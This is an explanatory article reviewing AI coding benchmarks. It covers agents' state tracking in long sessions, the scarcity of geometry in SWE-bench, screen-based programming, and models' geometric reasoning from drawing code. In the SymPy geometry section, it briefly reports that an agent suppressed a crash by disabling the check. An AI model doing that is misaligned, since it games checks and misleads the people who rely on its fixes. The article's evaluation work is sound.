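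If GLM-5 had the same chance of passing every round, these averages would correspond to a pass rate of about 82% per round without retries and about 99% with detailed feedback. The failure rate per round would be roughly 15 times lower with feedback, enough to extend a run from four or five rounds to more than 50. The actual chance of passing probably varies, since the server becomes more complicated with every round.

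The harness matters almost as much as the feedback. With the same retries and error messages, GLM-5 passed 57.0 rounds in OpenCode but only 15.1 in a modified mini-SWE-agent. Sobal and colleagues tested only open-weight models, because they estimated that one full set of runs would cost about $13,600 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $22,700 with GPT-5.5. So the results don't show how long the best current agents would last.

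### Rebuilding a program without its source code

In StaminaBench, the agent is told what has changed, whereas in *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) it has to find out for itself how a program behaves. The agent receives a finished program and its user documentation and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. It can run the original but can't read its code, and it has no internet access. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. Hidden tests, typically 770 per task, compare the two programs' behaviour.

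None of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested in early 2026 fully solved a task. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since.

Four of the models spent between 22.6% and 34.1% of their actions probing the original program. The agent has to carry what it learns from each probe into its own code. But the original stays available, so an agent that forgets a result can run the same command again. The agent has a harder time knowing what it hasn't yet checked. In 98.1% of runs the agent submitted its work before the time or step limit, yet no submission was complete. Either the agents misjudged how much was left or they gave up, and the figures don't show which.

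A long run isn't a sign that a model tracks state well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 868 commands per task, while Opus 4.7 used only 157 and did better. GPT-5.4 used a median of 17 and usually wrote nearly all of its code in one go.

### What goes wrong in failed runs

Records of failed runs show more directly whether agents lose track. In *LongCLI-Bench*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) manually examined 50 such records, mostly from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The benchmark's 20 tasks come from university assignments and real research and engineering work, and take experts more than 1,000 minutes on average.

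Many agents kept rerunning a failed command after only superficial changes, getting the same error each time, until they reached the step limit. Others treated a problem in the environment as a bug in their code and edited the wrong thing. In long runs, some stopped following earlier constraints or broke features that had worked. Syntax errors and similar slips rarely caused the failures. Feng and colleagues don't report how often each problem occurred.

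On average, agents passed over 98% of the checks on existing features, but they left all of those features working in only 70% to 88% of runs. Correcting mistakes could also cause new ones. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max kept the existing features intact on 85% of tasks after its second attempt, but on 80% after its third.

Some of the examples that Sobal and colleagues publish from StaminaBench are clear failures of state tracking. While renaming fields, Devstral 2 switched a function's name back and forth until the harness stopped it. Kimi K2.5 left an owner's e-mail address in a veterinary record after being asked to delete it. In another run, it renamed `Subscription` to `MealPlan` as asked but also renamed the field `subscription_tier`, which should have stayed the same.

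But the most common errors concerned which inputs the server should accept. For instance, the instructions say to replace a missing value with a default, but to reject an explicitly empty one for certain fields. Agents often treated the two cases alike, sometimes in the first version of the server, when there were no earlier changes to forget. Sobal and colleagues suspect that agents pay less attention to instructions as a session gets longer, but some of these errors are ordinary mistakes in reading a specification or writing code. An AI agent sorted the failures into types, so the counts are approximate.

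Failures on LongCLI-Bench also seem to start early. Between 38% and 52% of the runs by Codex and Claude Code completed less than 30% of the required steps. An agent that goes wrong near the beginning hasn't had much to keep track of, so poor planning or a misunderstanding of the task is a more likely cause than forgetting.

### Separating memory from coding skill

Most comparisons in these studies change several things at once. On LongCLI-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 16.7% of tasks unaided, 55.0% when it could use test results to correct its work, and 58.3% when it started with a plan written by a person. Test results can remind the agent of a forgotten requirement, but they can also help it find bugs that have nothing to do with memory. A plan shows the agent what remains to be done, but it also supplies decisions the agent might have got wrong.

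Comparing one long run with several short ones has a similar problem. In *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research group Seed, Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 17 tasks for 12 hours each. It scored 43.0 out of 100 when it worked continuously and 36.1 for the best of six separate two-hour attempts. Experience clearly helped, but each restart erased the agent's files as well as its memory of the work, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

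Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating memory. The researchers ran Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with a context window of either 200,000 or one million tokens, keeping the files and tools the same. The larger window raised the score by 5.8 points after two hours and by 4.4 after 12. Since the model was the same, a difference in coding skill can't explain the gain. Having more text in context evidently helps in a way that files and notes don't replace, though that text could include background material as well as the current state. The tasks cover science, mathematics and games as well as software.

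Lee's comparison separates the two abilities most clearly, because the models read every swap correctly but still gave wrong answers when they had to combine the swaps themselves. However, the comparison involves no software engineering.

StaminaBench could provide the equivalent test for coding. The test would start with a correct server from the middle of a run and give the next request to two copies of the same agent. One copy would have handled all the earlier requests, and the other would start fresh with the same code and an up-to-date specification. If the fresh copy fails less often, the long history is causing errors. If both fail equally often, the difficulty lies in the code or the request. The benchmark already has a correct specification for every round, so the main extra work would be running the agents.

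## Where does geometry turn up in software-engineering benchmarks?

Several of the projects SWE-bench takes its tasks from contain code about shapes and positions. SymPy can calculate where a line crosses a circle, Matplotlib works out where to draw each part of a chart, and Astropy converts between the coordinate systems that astronomers use. But very few SWE-bench tasks require an agent to reason about a shape. Some later benchmarks add screenshots, which test how well an agent reads a flat picture, but tasks about three-dimensional objects are still rare.

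### How many tasks involve geometry?

The name of each SWE-bench task begins with its repository, as in django__django-11099, so the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are easy to sort:

| Repository | Tasks | Share | Geometric code in the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 231 | 46.2% | an optional module for maps |
| SymPy | 75 | 15.0% | points, lines, polygons, rotations |
| Sphinx | 44 | 8.8% | – |
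| Matplotlib | 34 | 6.8% | chart layout, 3D plots |
| scikit-learn | 32 | 6.4% | distances between data points |
| Astropy | 22 | 4.4% | positions in the sky and on Earth |
| xarray | 22 | 4.4% | – |
| pytest | 19 | 3.8% | – |
| Pylint | 10 | 2.0% | – |
| Requests | 8 | 1.6% | – |
| seaborn | 2 | 0.4% | chart layout |
| Flask | 1 | 0.2% | – |

Brand and Denain (2025) warn in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that this concentration on a few projects limits how well the benchmark represents software work in general. They cite an Amazon analysis that classifies 87% of the tasks as bug fixes. An agent fixing a bug starts from a method someone else designed, so it seldom has to devise the method itself, even in a task about geometry.

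SymPy, Matplotlib and Astropy supply 131 tasks, about a quarter of the total, but most of these have nothing to do with shapes. SymPy is mainly a program for algebra, and only three of its tasks change its geometry module. In one, SymPy crashes if the user writes a number before the point it multiplies instead of after it. The second is the crash with a message about imaginary coordinates, which one agent suppressed by disabling the check. The third is about the distance between two points.

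Some bugs in geometric code have nothing to do with geometry. In the task matplotlib-23314, a user reports that the command for hiding three-dimensional plots has no effect. The human-written fix makes the drawing function stop early if the plot should be hidden.

A more substantial example is the Astropy task astropy-13398, which is to add a direct conversion from coordinates that rotate with the Earth to the compass direction and angle above the horizon at which an observer sees an object. The conversion involves three-dimensional rotations, but the developer who proposed the change had already included code for them in the issue.

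SymPy's three geometry tasks make up 0.6% of the benchmark. An agent that failed all three could still score 99.4%.

### A distance that ignores a dimension

The distance task, sympy-11618, is short enough to follow in full. A user asked SymPy for the distance between the points (2, 0) and (1, 0, 2), and the answer was 1. The first point has two coordinates and the second has three. If the first point lies in the plane where z = 0, the usual formula gives

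√((2 − 1)² + (0 − 0)² + (0 − 2)²) = √5, or about 2.24.

SymPy had left out the last term:

| Coordinate | First point | Second point | Squared difference | Before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 1 | 1 | counted |
| y | 0 | 0 | 0 | counted |
| z | missing | 2 | 4 | ignored |

The cause is a Python function called `zip`, which pairs the first items of two lists, then the second items, and so on. It stops without warning when the shorter list ends, so the 2 in the third position never entered the sum. The human fix fills the shorter list with zeros first. In simplified form, with the two points as lists `p` and `q`:

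```python
n = max(len(p), len(q))
p = p + [0] * (n - len(p))
q = q + [0] * (n - len(q))
distance = sqrt(sum((a - b)**2 for a, b in zip(p, q)))
```

The hidden test checks that the distance is now √5. To pass it, an agent has to know how `zip` treats lists of different lengths and how to add zeros to a list, but it doesn't have to picture the two points. The same four lines would work for measuring how far apart the prices of goods in two shops are.

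The task does contain one geometric decision, which is where to place a two-dimensional point in three-dimensional space. Placing it at z = 0 is a convention, and SymPy could reasonably have disallowed the comparison instead. But the agent doesn't have to make this decision, because the issue identifies `zip` as the cause of the bug and gives √5 as the correct answer.

Fixing other bugs in the same function could require more geometry. SymPy's documentation for the function also gives the distance from the point (1, 1) to the line through (3, 1) and (2, 2), which is √2. Someone repairing that calculation would need to know that the shortest path from a point to a line meets the line at a right angle.

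### How a test removes the picture

A unit test compares values, usually numbers or text, so whoever writes a test for geometric code must first express the spatial property in one of these forms. The agent works on formulas and lists, and it can often get the right output without considering what they represent.

One SymPy task, in a collection called *datasetF1 SBL T60*, involves a bug that is entirely about appearance. SymPy draws a sum sign out of text characters, and when a user printed a sum followed by "+ 3", the "+ 3" and the expression being summed came out on different lines. A person sees the fault at a glance. The test, `test_pretty_sum`, compares SymPy's output with the expected text character by character, so an agent can solve the task by counting rows and changing the number that sets the height of the middle line.

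Comparing pictures doesn't necessarily help. The hidden test for the Matplotlib task above checks that a figure with an invisible 3D plot looks the same as an empty figure, so an agent passes by drawing nothing.

### Does working with symbols count as geometry?

There is a good argument that solving a geometric problem with algebra counts as doing geometry. Mathematicians have solved many geometric problems by algebra alone since the seventeenth century, when Descartes and his contemporaries began to describe curves with equations. Computer graphics and engineering software use the same approach. A surveyor who calculates the area of a field from the coordinates of its corners has done geometry, even if she never pictured the field.

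Another SWE-bench Verified task, sympy-15349, supports this argument better than the distance task does. It concerns quaternions, sets of four numbers that can describe a rotation in three dimensions. SymPy can convert a quaternion into formulas for the new position of any point. For a rotation by an angle θ around the x-axis, it produced

y′ = y cos θ + z sin θ
z′ = y sin θ + z cos θ

when the first line should have been y′ = y cos θ − z sin θ.

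At 45 degrees, the sine and cosine are both about 0.71, so the faulty formulas send the points (y, z) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the same place, (0.71, 0.71). No rotation can do that, because rotations preserve the distance between points. Someone can also find this geometric fault through algebra, because the formulas multiply areas by cos² θ − sin² θ, which is zero at 45 degrees, while a rotation always multiplies them by 1.

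Passing the task is weaker evidence, however. The user who reported the bug had already noticed that one of the two sines should be negative, and the human fix changes a single plus sign to a minus. Changing the wrong sine also gives a valid rotation, but in the opposite direction, so an agent that guessed between the two would pass half the time. An agent could also remember the correct formula, which is in many textbooks. Passing the hidden tests therefore doesn't show that an agent reasoned about rotations.

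SWE-bench is a poor test of geometry because it has few geometry tasks and their descriptions reveal most of the geometry, not because it uses symbols.

### SWE-bench with pictures

Only 5.6% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench have an image. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built *SWE-bench Multimodal* to collect tasks in which images matter. They chose 17 JavaScript projects that produce something visible, such as web pages, diagrams, charts or maps, and searched about 135,000 pull requests for issues or tests with a picture or video. They found 1,478 candidates and were able to install and test 679. After removing tasks with unreliable tests or no possible solution, they had 619 (the abstract gives 617), with 517 in the test set and 102 in a public development set.

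The issues contain 862 images, most of which fall into seven groups:

| What the image shows | Number |
|---|---|
| Websites | 401 |
| Code | 194 |
| Diagrams | 107 |
| Error messages | 54 |
| Computer art | 38 |
| Maps | 35 |
| Charts | 28 |

Website screenshots can involve spatial relations, such as a button covering part of a menu. Pictures of code and error messages mostly show text. The diagrams, maps and charts come closest to geometry, but nearly everything they show is two-dimensional.

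For 69 of the tasks, the tests compare screenshots pixel by pixel. This can catch visual faults that an ordinary unit test would miss, though the agent may produce the right picture by changing one number in a style file.

Yang and colleagues judged that the images were necessary for 83.5% of the tasks that had them in the issue. When they removed the images from the development set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate fell from 16% to 13% and GPT-4o's fell from 11% to 8%, a loss of about three tasks each. Even on tasks where people considered the images necessary, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate only halved, from 17.6% to 8.8%. Evidently, either the text of an issue contains more help than people expected, or a model can sometimes guess the fault from the code.

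The best result on the test set in 2024 was 12.2%. Poor vision was only one reason the score was so low. Many agents at the time also had tools that worked only with Python. One of them, Agentless, solved no tasks on the development set until the researchers spent 15 hours writing a component to read JavaScript.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. In July 2026 Anthropic reported 59.4% for Claude Opus 5, up from 38.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reported 54.7% in September. According to the July system card, Anthropic uses the development set minus one task that didn't work on its systems, which leaves 101 tasks. The comparable 2024 result is therefore Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 16% on the development set, not the 12.2% from the test set. The difference between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 is about five tasks.

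Claude Opus 5 does much better on the versions of SWE-bench without images. Anthropic measured 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 89.5% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. The high Multilingual score suggests that unfamiliar languages aren't the main reason for the gap, which leaves the images as a plausible cause.

Faulty tests could also affect SWE-bench Multimodal scores. Yang and colleagues removed 24 impossible tasks, but the benchmark was never reviewed as strictly as SWE-bench Verified, and a typical task has a single fail-to-pass test. Repeating the 2024 experiment on a current model, with and without the images, would show how much of the 59.4% depends on seeing them. Anthropic's system cards don't include that comparison.

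### Programming by looking at the screen

In SWE-bench Multimodal, the agent still edits files through text commands. *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) gives the agent screenshots of the code editor VS Code and lets it only move the mouse, click and type. The benchmark's tasks come from 15 sets, 13 of them adapted from existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench and SWE-bench Multimodal. In other sets, the agent has to recreate a web page from a picture or write the code for a given chart.

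With the screen alone, agents using models from 2025 averaged 22.9%. When Aggarwal and Welleck also let them edit files and run shell commands directly, the average rose to 50.7%, and the results were often close to those of agents designed for programming. The models were the same, so a lack of programming knowledge can't explain the difference.

One cause was that the agents were poor at visual grounding, which means connecting what is on the screen with the right place to act. They struggled even though most received a list of the buttons and text fields with each screenshot and could select an item from it instead of aiming at it. They also failed to use editor features that would have made some tasks trivial. The 28-point gap therefore combines weak vision with unfamiliarity with the software. Direct commands also take far fewer steps than clicking through menus.

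The Programming with Pixels results are old by the standards of the field. On OSWorld 2.0, a newer test of computer use, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scores 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% when only fully completed tasks count. The tasks differ, so the two benchmarks' scores aren't directly comparable, but current models clearly do a lot of work through a screen.

### Flat screens and solid objects

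A screenshot of a web page shows everything that matters about its layout. If a box is 600 pixels wide and the text inside it is 620, the 20-pixel overflow is visible. A single picture of a solid object, however, leaves out part of its shape. A tin can that is as tall as it is wide looks square from the side and round from above. Someone with only the side view can't tell it from a cube, and someone with both views must combine them into one shape. An agent could find every misplaced button on a website and still be unable to combine views in this way.

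Researchers who study spatial ability in AI models test more than whether a model can read images. *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (Vira and Harris, 2026) defines spatial competence as keeping a consistent internal model of an environment and using it to work out structure and plan actions under constraints. *Unfolding Spatial Cognition* (Li, Bigverdi and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing benchmarks mostly test reasoning in words and neglect visual simulation, in which a person imagines a shape changing over several steps. By either standard, finding a fault in a screenshot is a small part of spatial ability.

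FrontierSWE v2, a benchmark of long coding tasks, comes closer to three-dimensional work. One of its tasks is to use the graphics standard OpenGL to build a renderer, a program that turns a description of a scene into a picture. The renderer has to be good enough to run a flight simulator.

A renderer depends on three-dimensional geometry throughout. In the simplest case, the camera is at the point (0, 0, 0) and looks along the z-axis. A point (x, y, z) in front of it then appears in the picture at

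(x/z, y/z).

Dividing x and y by z makes distant objects look smaller. A point at (2, 1, 4) appears at (0.5, 0.25), and so does a point at (4, 2, 8), which is twice as far away. The renderer has to compare their distances and draw the nearer one, or the pilot in a flight simulator would see a runway through the hill in front of it. The aircraft also moves and tilts, so the program must recalculate the scene's coordinates relative to the camera's position and direction for every frame.

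All these formulas are in textbooks, so an agent can type them in without picturing the scene. But a renderer combines many of them, and the issue doesn't point to a single faulty line as it does in the SymPy tasks. If the agent can view the pictures its program draws, it also has to recognise faults such as a wing that points the wrong way and trace them back to the code, which tests geometric understanding far better than adding zeros to a list.

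It's hard to tell how well models do at this kind of work, because Epoch AI's data export for FrontierSWE v2 has separate scores for implementation, performance and research but none for the visual-reasoning tasks. Anthropic reports overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.57 for Claude Fable 5.1, 0.52 for Claude Opus 5, 0.48 for Claude Fable 5 and 0.32 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.1 led on 22 of the 33 tasks for which every model had a score, and Anthropic found no major area of weakness, but it doesn't give a separate score for the renderer.

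Terminal-Bench 4.0 has the same limitation. Agents carry out its 66 tasks through the command line, and some involve computer-aided design, but the overall score combines these with computational biology, formal proofs and other subjects. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, which doesn't show whether it solved the design tasks.

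## Can models work out geometry from text and code alone?

A model that fails to repair a layout from a screenshot may have misread the picture, or read it correctly and reasoned badly. Researchers can separate the two by replacing the picture with coordinates, a description or the code that draws the figure. Misreading the picture then can't explain a failure, though poor arithmetic or misreading the code still can.

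Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, gave models many of the same spatial tasks as text and as images, and BenchCAD, a benchmark about computer-designed parts, pairs questions on pictures with questions on code. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) uses text alone, with over 3,800 questions. For school geometry, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TriGeoBench*, tested models on 1,000 problems from Chinese exams. Each model received the problems as text only, with the figure as a picture, and with the figure as code in TikZ, a drawing language:

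| Model | Text only | Text and picture | Text and drawing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 81.8% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 75.8% | 74.2% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 66.8% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.5% | 43.0% | 52.1% |

GPT-5.4 scored only half a point higher when exact code replaced the picture, so misreading pictures probably causes few of its errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained nine points, but it was the best of nine models at copying the figures into TikZ, so it could evidently read them. Wang and colleagues suspect that answer formats or grading affected its score. If anything, the gains overstate how much misreading pictures lowers scores, because the code can give away exact lengths. The comparison's one clear weakness is that models can solve many of these problems from the words alone.

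### A figure from two lines of code

The following program, in the drawing language Asymptote, draws a square and a right-angled triangle. Each line of code joins a list of points, and `cycle` closes the outline.

```
draw((0,0)--(4,0)--(4,4)--(0,4)--cycle);
draw((2,1)--(6,1)--(2,5)--cycle);
```

Suppose the question is how large an area lies inside both shapes. Someone who reads the code one line at a time learns that the square has an area of 16 and the triangle an area of 8. Neither line contains the overlap, which takes several more steps:

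1. The triangle begins at x = 2 and y = 1, and the square ends at x = 4 and y = 4. Without the triangle's sloping side, they would share a rectangle 2 wide and 3 high, with an area of 6.
2. The sloping side runs from (6, 1) to (2, 5). At every point on it, x + y = 7, and inside the triangle x + y is less than 7.
3. At the square's corner (4, 4), x + y = 8, so this corner lies outside the triangle.
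4. The sloping side crosses the square's edges at (4, 3) and (3, 4). It cuts off a small triangle with two sides of length 1 and an area of 0.5.
5. The overlap is therefore 6 − 0.5 = 5.5.

The shared region is a pentagon with corners at (2, 1), (4, 1), (4, 3), (3, 4) and (2, 4), and only (2, 1) appears in the code. A model that skips step 3 will answer 6. That answer would be correct if the triangle's other corners were (7, 1) and (2, 6), because the sloping side would then pass through (4, 4).

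This task is difficult for a different reason than state tracking. Swapping the two lines of code produces the same figure, so there is no sequence of changes to follow. The model has to combine the two shapes and find a relation that the code doesn't mention. It can do this with algebra, by cutting the triangle along each side of the square in turn, without picturing anything.

### Reading drawing code: GeoGramBench

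Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *GeoGramBench*, collected 500 questions of this kind. Each has a short text, drawing code and a numerical answer. The researchers searched about 905,000 maths problems for ones with Asymptote code, and four experts checked and rewrote the best candidates. This produced 392 questions, and another 108 came from existing benchmarks. The researchers sorted them by the complexity of the figure and had 19 models answer each question eight times. Three of the models show the range:

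| Level | What the code draws | Questions | GPT-5 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive | one or two basic shapes | 102 | 90.4% | 89.1% | 40.0% |
| Compositional | several shapes and their relations | 279 | 84.6% | 79.1% | 21.4% |
| Abstract | solids, folding, rotation, repeated steps | 119 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 4.5% |
| All | | 500 | 75.0% | 74.0% | 21.4% |

GPT-5 scored 39.26% on the abstract level, and no model reached 50%. Luo and colleagues conclude that models can read individual shapes from code but struggle to assemble them into a consistent whole. In the answers they examined, models often confused clockwise with anticlockwise, and they rarely added a helpful extra line to a figure, calculating with coordinates instead.

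Three further experiments rule out some simpler explanations, at least for the smaller models involved. Translating 47 problems from Asymptote into Python plotting code changed one model's accuracy by less than a point. Making another model reason for 77% longer didn't improve its accuracy. Training that model on 300 of the questions raised its score on the others by only 3.6 points, and most of that gain came from the first 100.

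On the abstract level, however, GPT-5 did worse than the older o1 on questions that ask for an area or a volume, which make up 73 of the 119. It answered about 20% of these correctly, compared with 36% for o1, although it did better on most other kinds of question. (GPT-5's published scores for the separate question types would average 42%, not 39%, so at least one of the figures is wrong.) GPT-5 is the stronger model, so such a large gap is odd, and it is a reason to check the questions as well as the model.

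### When the code contradicts the question

Drawing code often contains the answer. For example, if the question is about the radius of a circle, the code may state it. Luo and colleagues therefore changed many of the coordinates, and some of the figures no longer match their questions.

In one published example, the model has to find how many times longer the segment EC is than BE, and the correct answer is 3. The original code placed B, E and C at −1, 0 and 3 on a line, so a model could read the ratio from the coordinates. The revised code moves C to 4, so a model that measures the figure gets 4 and fails. To get 3, the model has to work from the text and use the code only to see which points are connected. People do the same with exam diagrams marked "not to scale", but the models got no such warning.

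This can combine with a real mistake, as in another example. A four-sided figure ABCD has angles of 110° at B and 100° at C, so the angles at A and D add up to 150°. Lines divide each of these last two angles into thirds, and the task is to find the angle AFD, where F is the higher of two points at which the lines meet. The triangle AFD contains two thirds of the angle at A and two thirds of the angle at D, 100° in total, which leaves 80° at F.

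QwQ-32B used one third instead of two thirds and got 130°. Because this didn't fit the coordinates, it calculated the angle from them instead and answered 81°. Putting F on the wrong lines was a geometric error, but the coordinates couldn't correct it because they make the angle at C 90° instead of 100°.

At least one published answer also appears to be wrong. In a rectangle ABCD, M is the midpoint of AD, triangle AMC has an area of 12, and AD is 1.5 times as long as AB. The triangle covers a quarter of the rectangle, so the rectangle's area is 48 and AD is √72, or about 8.5. The benchmark's answer for AD is 8, which fits the proportions of the drawing but not the ratio in the text.

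Nobody has counted how many of the 500 questions have such problems, so the abstract scores may understate how well models assemble a figure. A fair check would rerun the same questions with accurate coordinates and ask for a quantity that the code doesn't reveal. An easier check would be to state in the prompt that the figure isn't to scale.

Luo and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.5 points lower on competition problems with drawing code than on problems without it. But the two groups contained different problems, and only five problems had code. In TriGeoBench, where the problems stayed the same, all nine models did at least slightly better with code than with text alone. So drawing code that matches the question doesn't seem to be an obstacle in itself.

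*NoReGeo* (2026) raises the broader objection that tests like GeoGramBench mix geometric judgement with code reading and multi-step inference. Its own questions need only one step, such as deciding whether three points lie on a line.

### Writing geometric code: GeoCodeBench

*Benchmarking PhD-Level Coding in 3D Geometric Computer Vision* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write geometric code. Its benchmark, GeoCodeBench, consists of 100 functions from research software for 3D vision, the field that reconstructs scenes from photographs and other sensor data. The software accompanies papers from three 2025 conferences, so models are less likely to have seen the code in training.

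GeoCodeBench deletes the body of a function and gives the model the accompanying paper, the rest of the source file and a template to fill in. The model has one attempt and cannot run its code. An AI coding tool wrote ten tests for each function, and experts reviewed them. Unlike SWE-bench, GeoCodeBench gives partial credit, so a model's score is the average share of tests it passes.

| Model | Overall | General tasks | Research tasks |
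|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.6% | 42.8% | 29.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1% | 37.2% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.4% | 33.8% | 26.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 30.4% | 34.6% | 25.1% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 26.9% | 29.7% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 23.5% | 22.7% | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.0% | 27.2% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 14.3% | 16.8% | 11.3% |

The 55 general tasks require standard knowledge, such as how to convert between coordinate systems or apply a formula from optics. The 45 research tasks require a paper's new method or an unusual combination of existing ones. Seven of the eight models did worse on the research tasks.

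GPT-5's overall score is uncertain. The full text of *Benchmarking PhD-Level Coding in 3D Geometric Computer Vision* gives 36.6%, but the abstract on the CVPR conference website gives 28.0%. The two abstracts are otherwise almost identical, and neither explains the difference. The researchers relaxed the tests for some functions that have more than one correct solution. If they did this between versions, it could have raised the score, but this is a guess.

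Giving a model more of the paper didn't always help. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did best when the text stopped after the methods section, Qwen3-Coder and Doubao Seed 1.6 did better with more text, and GPT-5's score hardly changed. Scores on the general tasks depended little on the paper. On the research tasks, the methods section helped, but the remaining pages often lowered the score.

### What the models got right and wrong

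One function that some models solved concerns two cameras photographing the same scene. A lamp's position in the first photograph fixes its direction from that camera but not its distance. The lamp's possible locations therefore form a line in the second photograph, called the epipolar line. The function measures how far matching points in the two photographs are from their epipolar lines.

GPT-5 calculated the distances directly from the pixel positions, while DeepSeek-R1 first converted the positions into coordinates that don't depend on the camera's lens. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, and both gave the right answers. Models can evidently do more with this kind of geometry than copy one formula.

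Other functions turn on what a word means. The supplement to *Benchmarking PhD-Level Coding in 3D Geometric Computer Vision* describes one that returns the "distance to a Gaussian surface". Many 3D programs build scenes out of soft ellipsoids called Gaussians, and in the simplest case the ellipsoid is a sphere. If the sphere has a radius of 2 and a point lies 6 units from its centre, there are three possible answers:

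| Meaning of "distance" | Result |
|---|---|
| from the centre to the surface, towards the point (the reference solution) | 2 |
| from the centre to the point, measured in radii (the model's solution) | 3 |
| from the surface to the point (the everyday meaning) | 4 |

The model's version is a standard measure in statistics, and its code handled the ellipsoid's position, rotation and size correctly. The code failed because the reference solution calculates something else.

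A second function computes the direction a surface faces at a corner where several triangles meet. The reference solution gives larger triangles more weight, while the model counted them all equally. If one triangle faces upwards and has nine times the area of another that faces sideways, the weighted direction is 6 degrees from vertical and the unweighted one is 45. Both methods are reasonable, but only the weighted one passes. The reference solution also returns a fixed upward direction for corners that belong to no triangle, a programming choice that geometry alone doesn't determine.

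### Weak geometry or missing conventions?

Li and colleagues interpret the low scores as a gap between knowing 3D geometry and putting it into code. In the supplement, they attribute errors like the one about distance to limited reasoning, because models fall back on the most common textbook definition. But a human specialist new to the project might make the same choice unless the paper or the surrounding code made the intended meaning clear. Some of these failures may therefore reflect hidden requirements, like those in SWE-bench, more than poor spatial ability.

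Conventions probably don't explain all the failures. The models could read the paper and the rest of the file, and they often produced arrays of the wrong type or dimensions, which is a programming error. GPT-5 also passed only 41.7% of the tests on coordinate changes and similar transformations, the most basic geometric category. But even in that category, a correct formula fails if the project's cameras point along a different axis than the model assumed. The researchers chose the published examples to illustrate particular mistakes, so the examples don't show how common each mistake is.

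A better control would be to add a few sentences to each task that define every quantity, the direction of each axis and the treatment of special cases, and then run the same models again. If most failures disappeared, missing conventions would have caused them. If few did, the researchers could test the models on equally new functions from a field without geometry, such as language processing. A model that did equally badly there would have trouble with unfamiliar research code in general. Asking 3D-vision researchers to complete the original functions from the same material would show what score is realistic.

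*Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke, 2026) ran a simpler version of this control on eight small models trained only on text and code. All eight wrote nearly perfect drawing code when the instructions gave the position, size and colour of every shape. When the instructions only named what to draw, the models' average scores ranged from 1.75 to 3.57 out of 5, so writing the code was not the main difficulty. But these are flat pictures of 24 by 24 pixels, and drawing a flag or a plant also requires knowing what it looks like.

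Newer models also had trouble with conventions in Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*, published in June 2026. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, wrote 80 questions about 3D scenes and gave them to models as text and structured data. GPT-5.5 scored 93.8%, but all 16 models failed the same two questions. One was to find the direction to a character's left, and the other was to calculate a turning angle that is positive when the target is on the left.

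Programs usually find such a direction with the cross product, which combines two directions into a third at right angles to both. Swapping the two directions reverses the result. If y is up and the character faces along −z, "forward × up" points right and "up × forward" points left. Most models used the wrong order. Snap also marked answers wrong if they left out a required operation or the final answer line, so the format caused some of the failures. Still, a program that turns a character the wrong way is broken, whether the model misunderstood a convention or is weak at geometry.

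### Results from 2026 models

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public scores for current models on GeoGramBench or GeoCodeBench. The results above come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 has the same weaknesses. Scores on related tests suggest that the best models have improved a lot. Snorkel AI has already archived *SnorkelSpatial*, a set of text questions about a two-dimensional grid world, on which GPT-5.4 scored 99%. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles that doesn't test geometry in code.

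Peng, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Solving Is Not Drawing*. They gave five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 954 olympiad geometry problems in words and asked for Asymptote code to draw the figures. On average, only 36% of the programs ran. GPT-5.4-mini also served as the judge, comparing the figures with human drawings and scoring them 47 out of 100 on average.

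Peng and colleagues conclude that models can solve geometry problems without being able to draw them. But they didn't have the models solve the same problems they drew, and relied on published scores from a different set. A program may fail to run only because of a typing error in Asymptote, a less common language, so the 36% measures knowledge of Asymptote as much as geometry. An agent that could run its program and read the error message would probably fix many of these errors.

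*PixelBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on a late-2026 model. It turned pictures into lists of colours and grids of numbers, where each number stands for the colour of one pixel. The models saw only this text and chose what the picture showed from ten options, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. GPT-6 Astra was right 67.5% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 39.2% and Claude Opus 5 35.3%.

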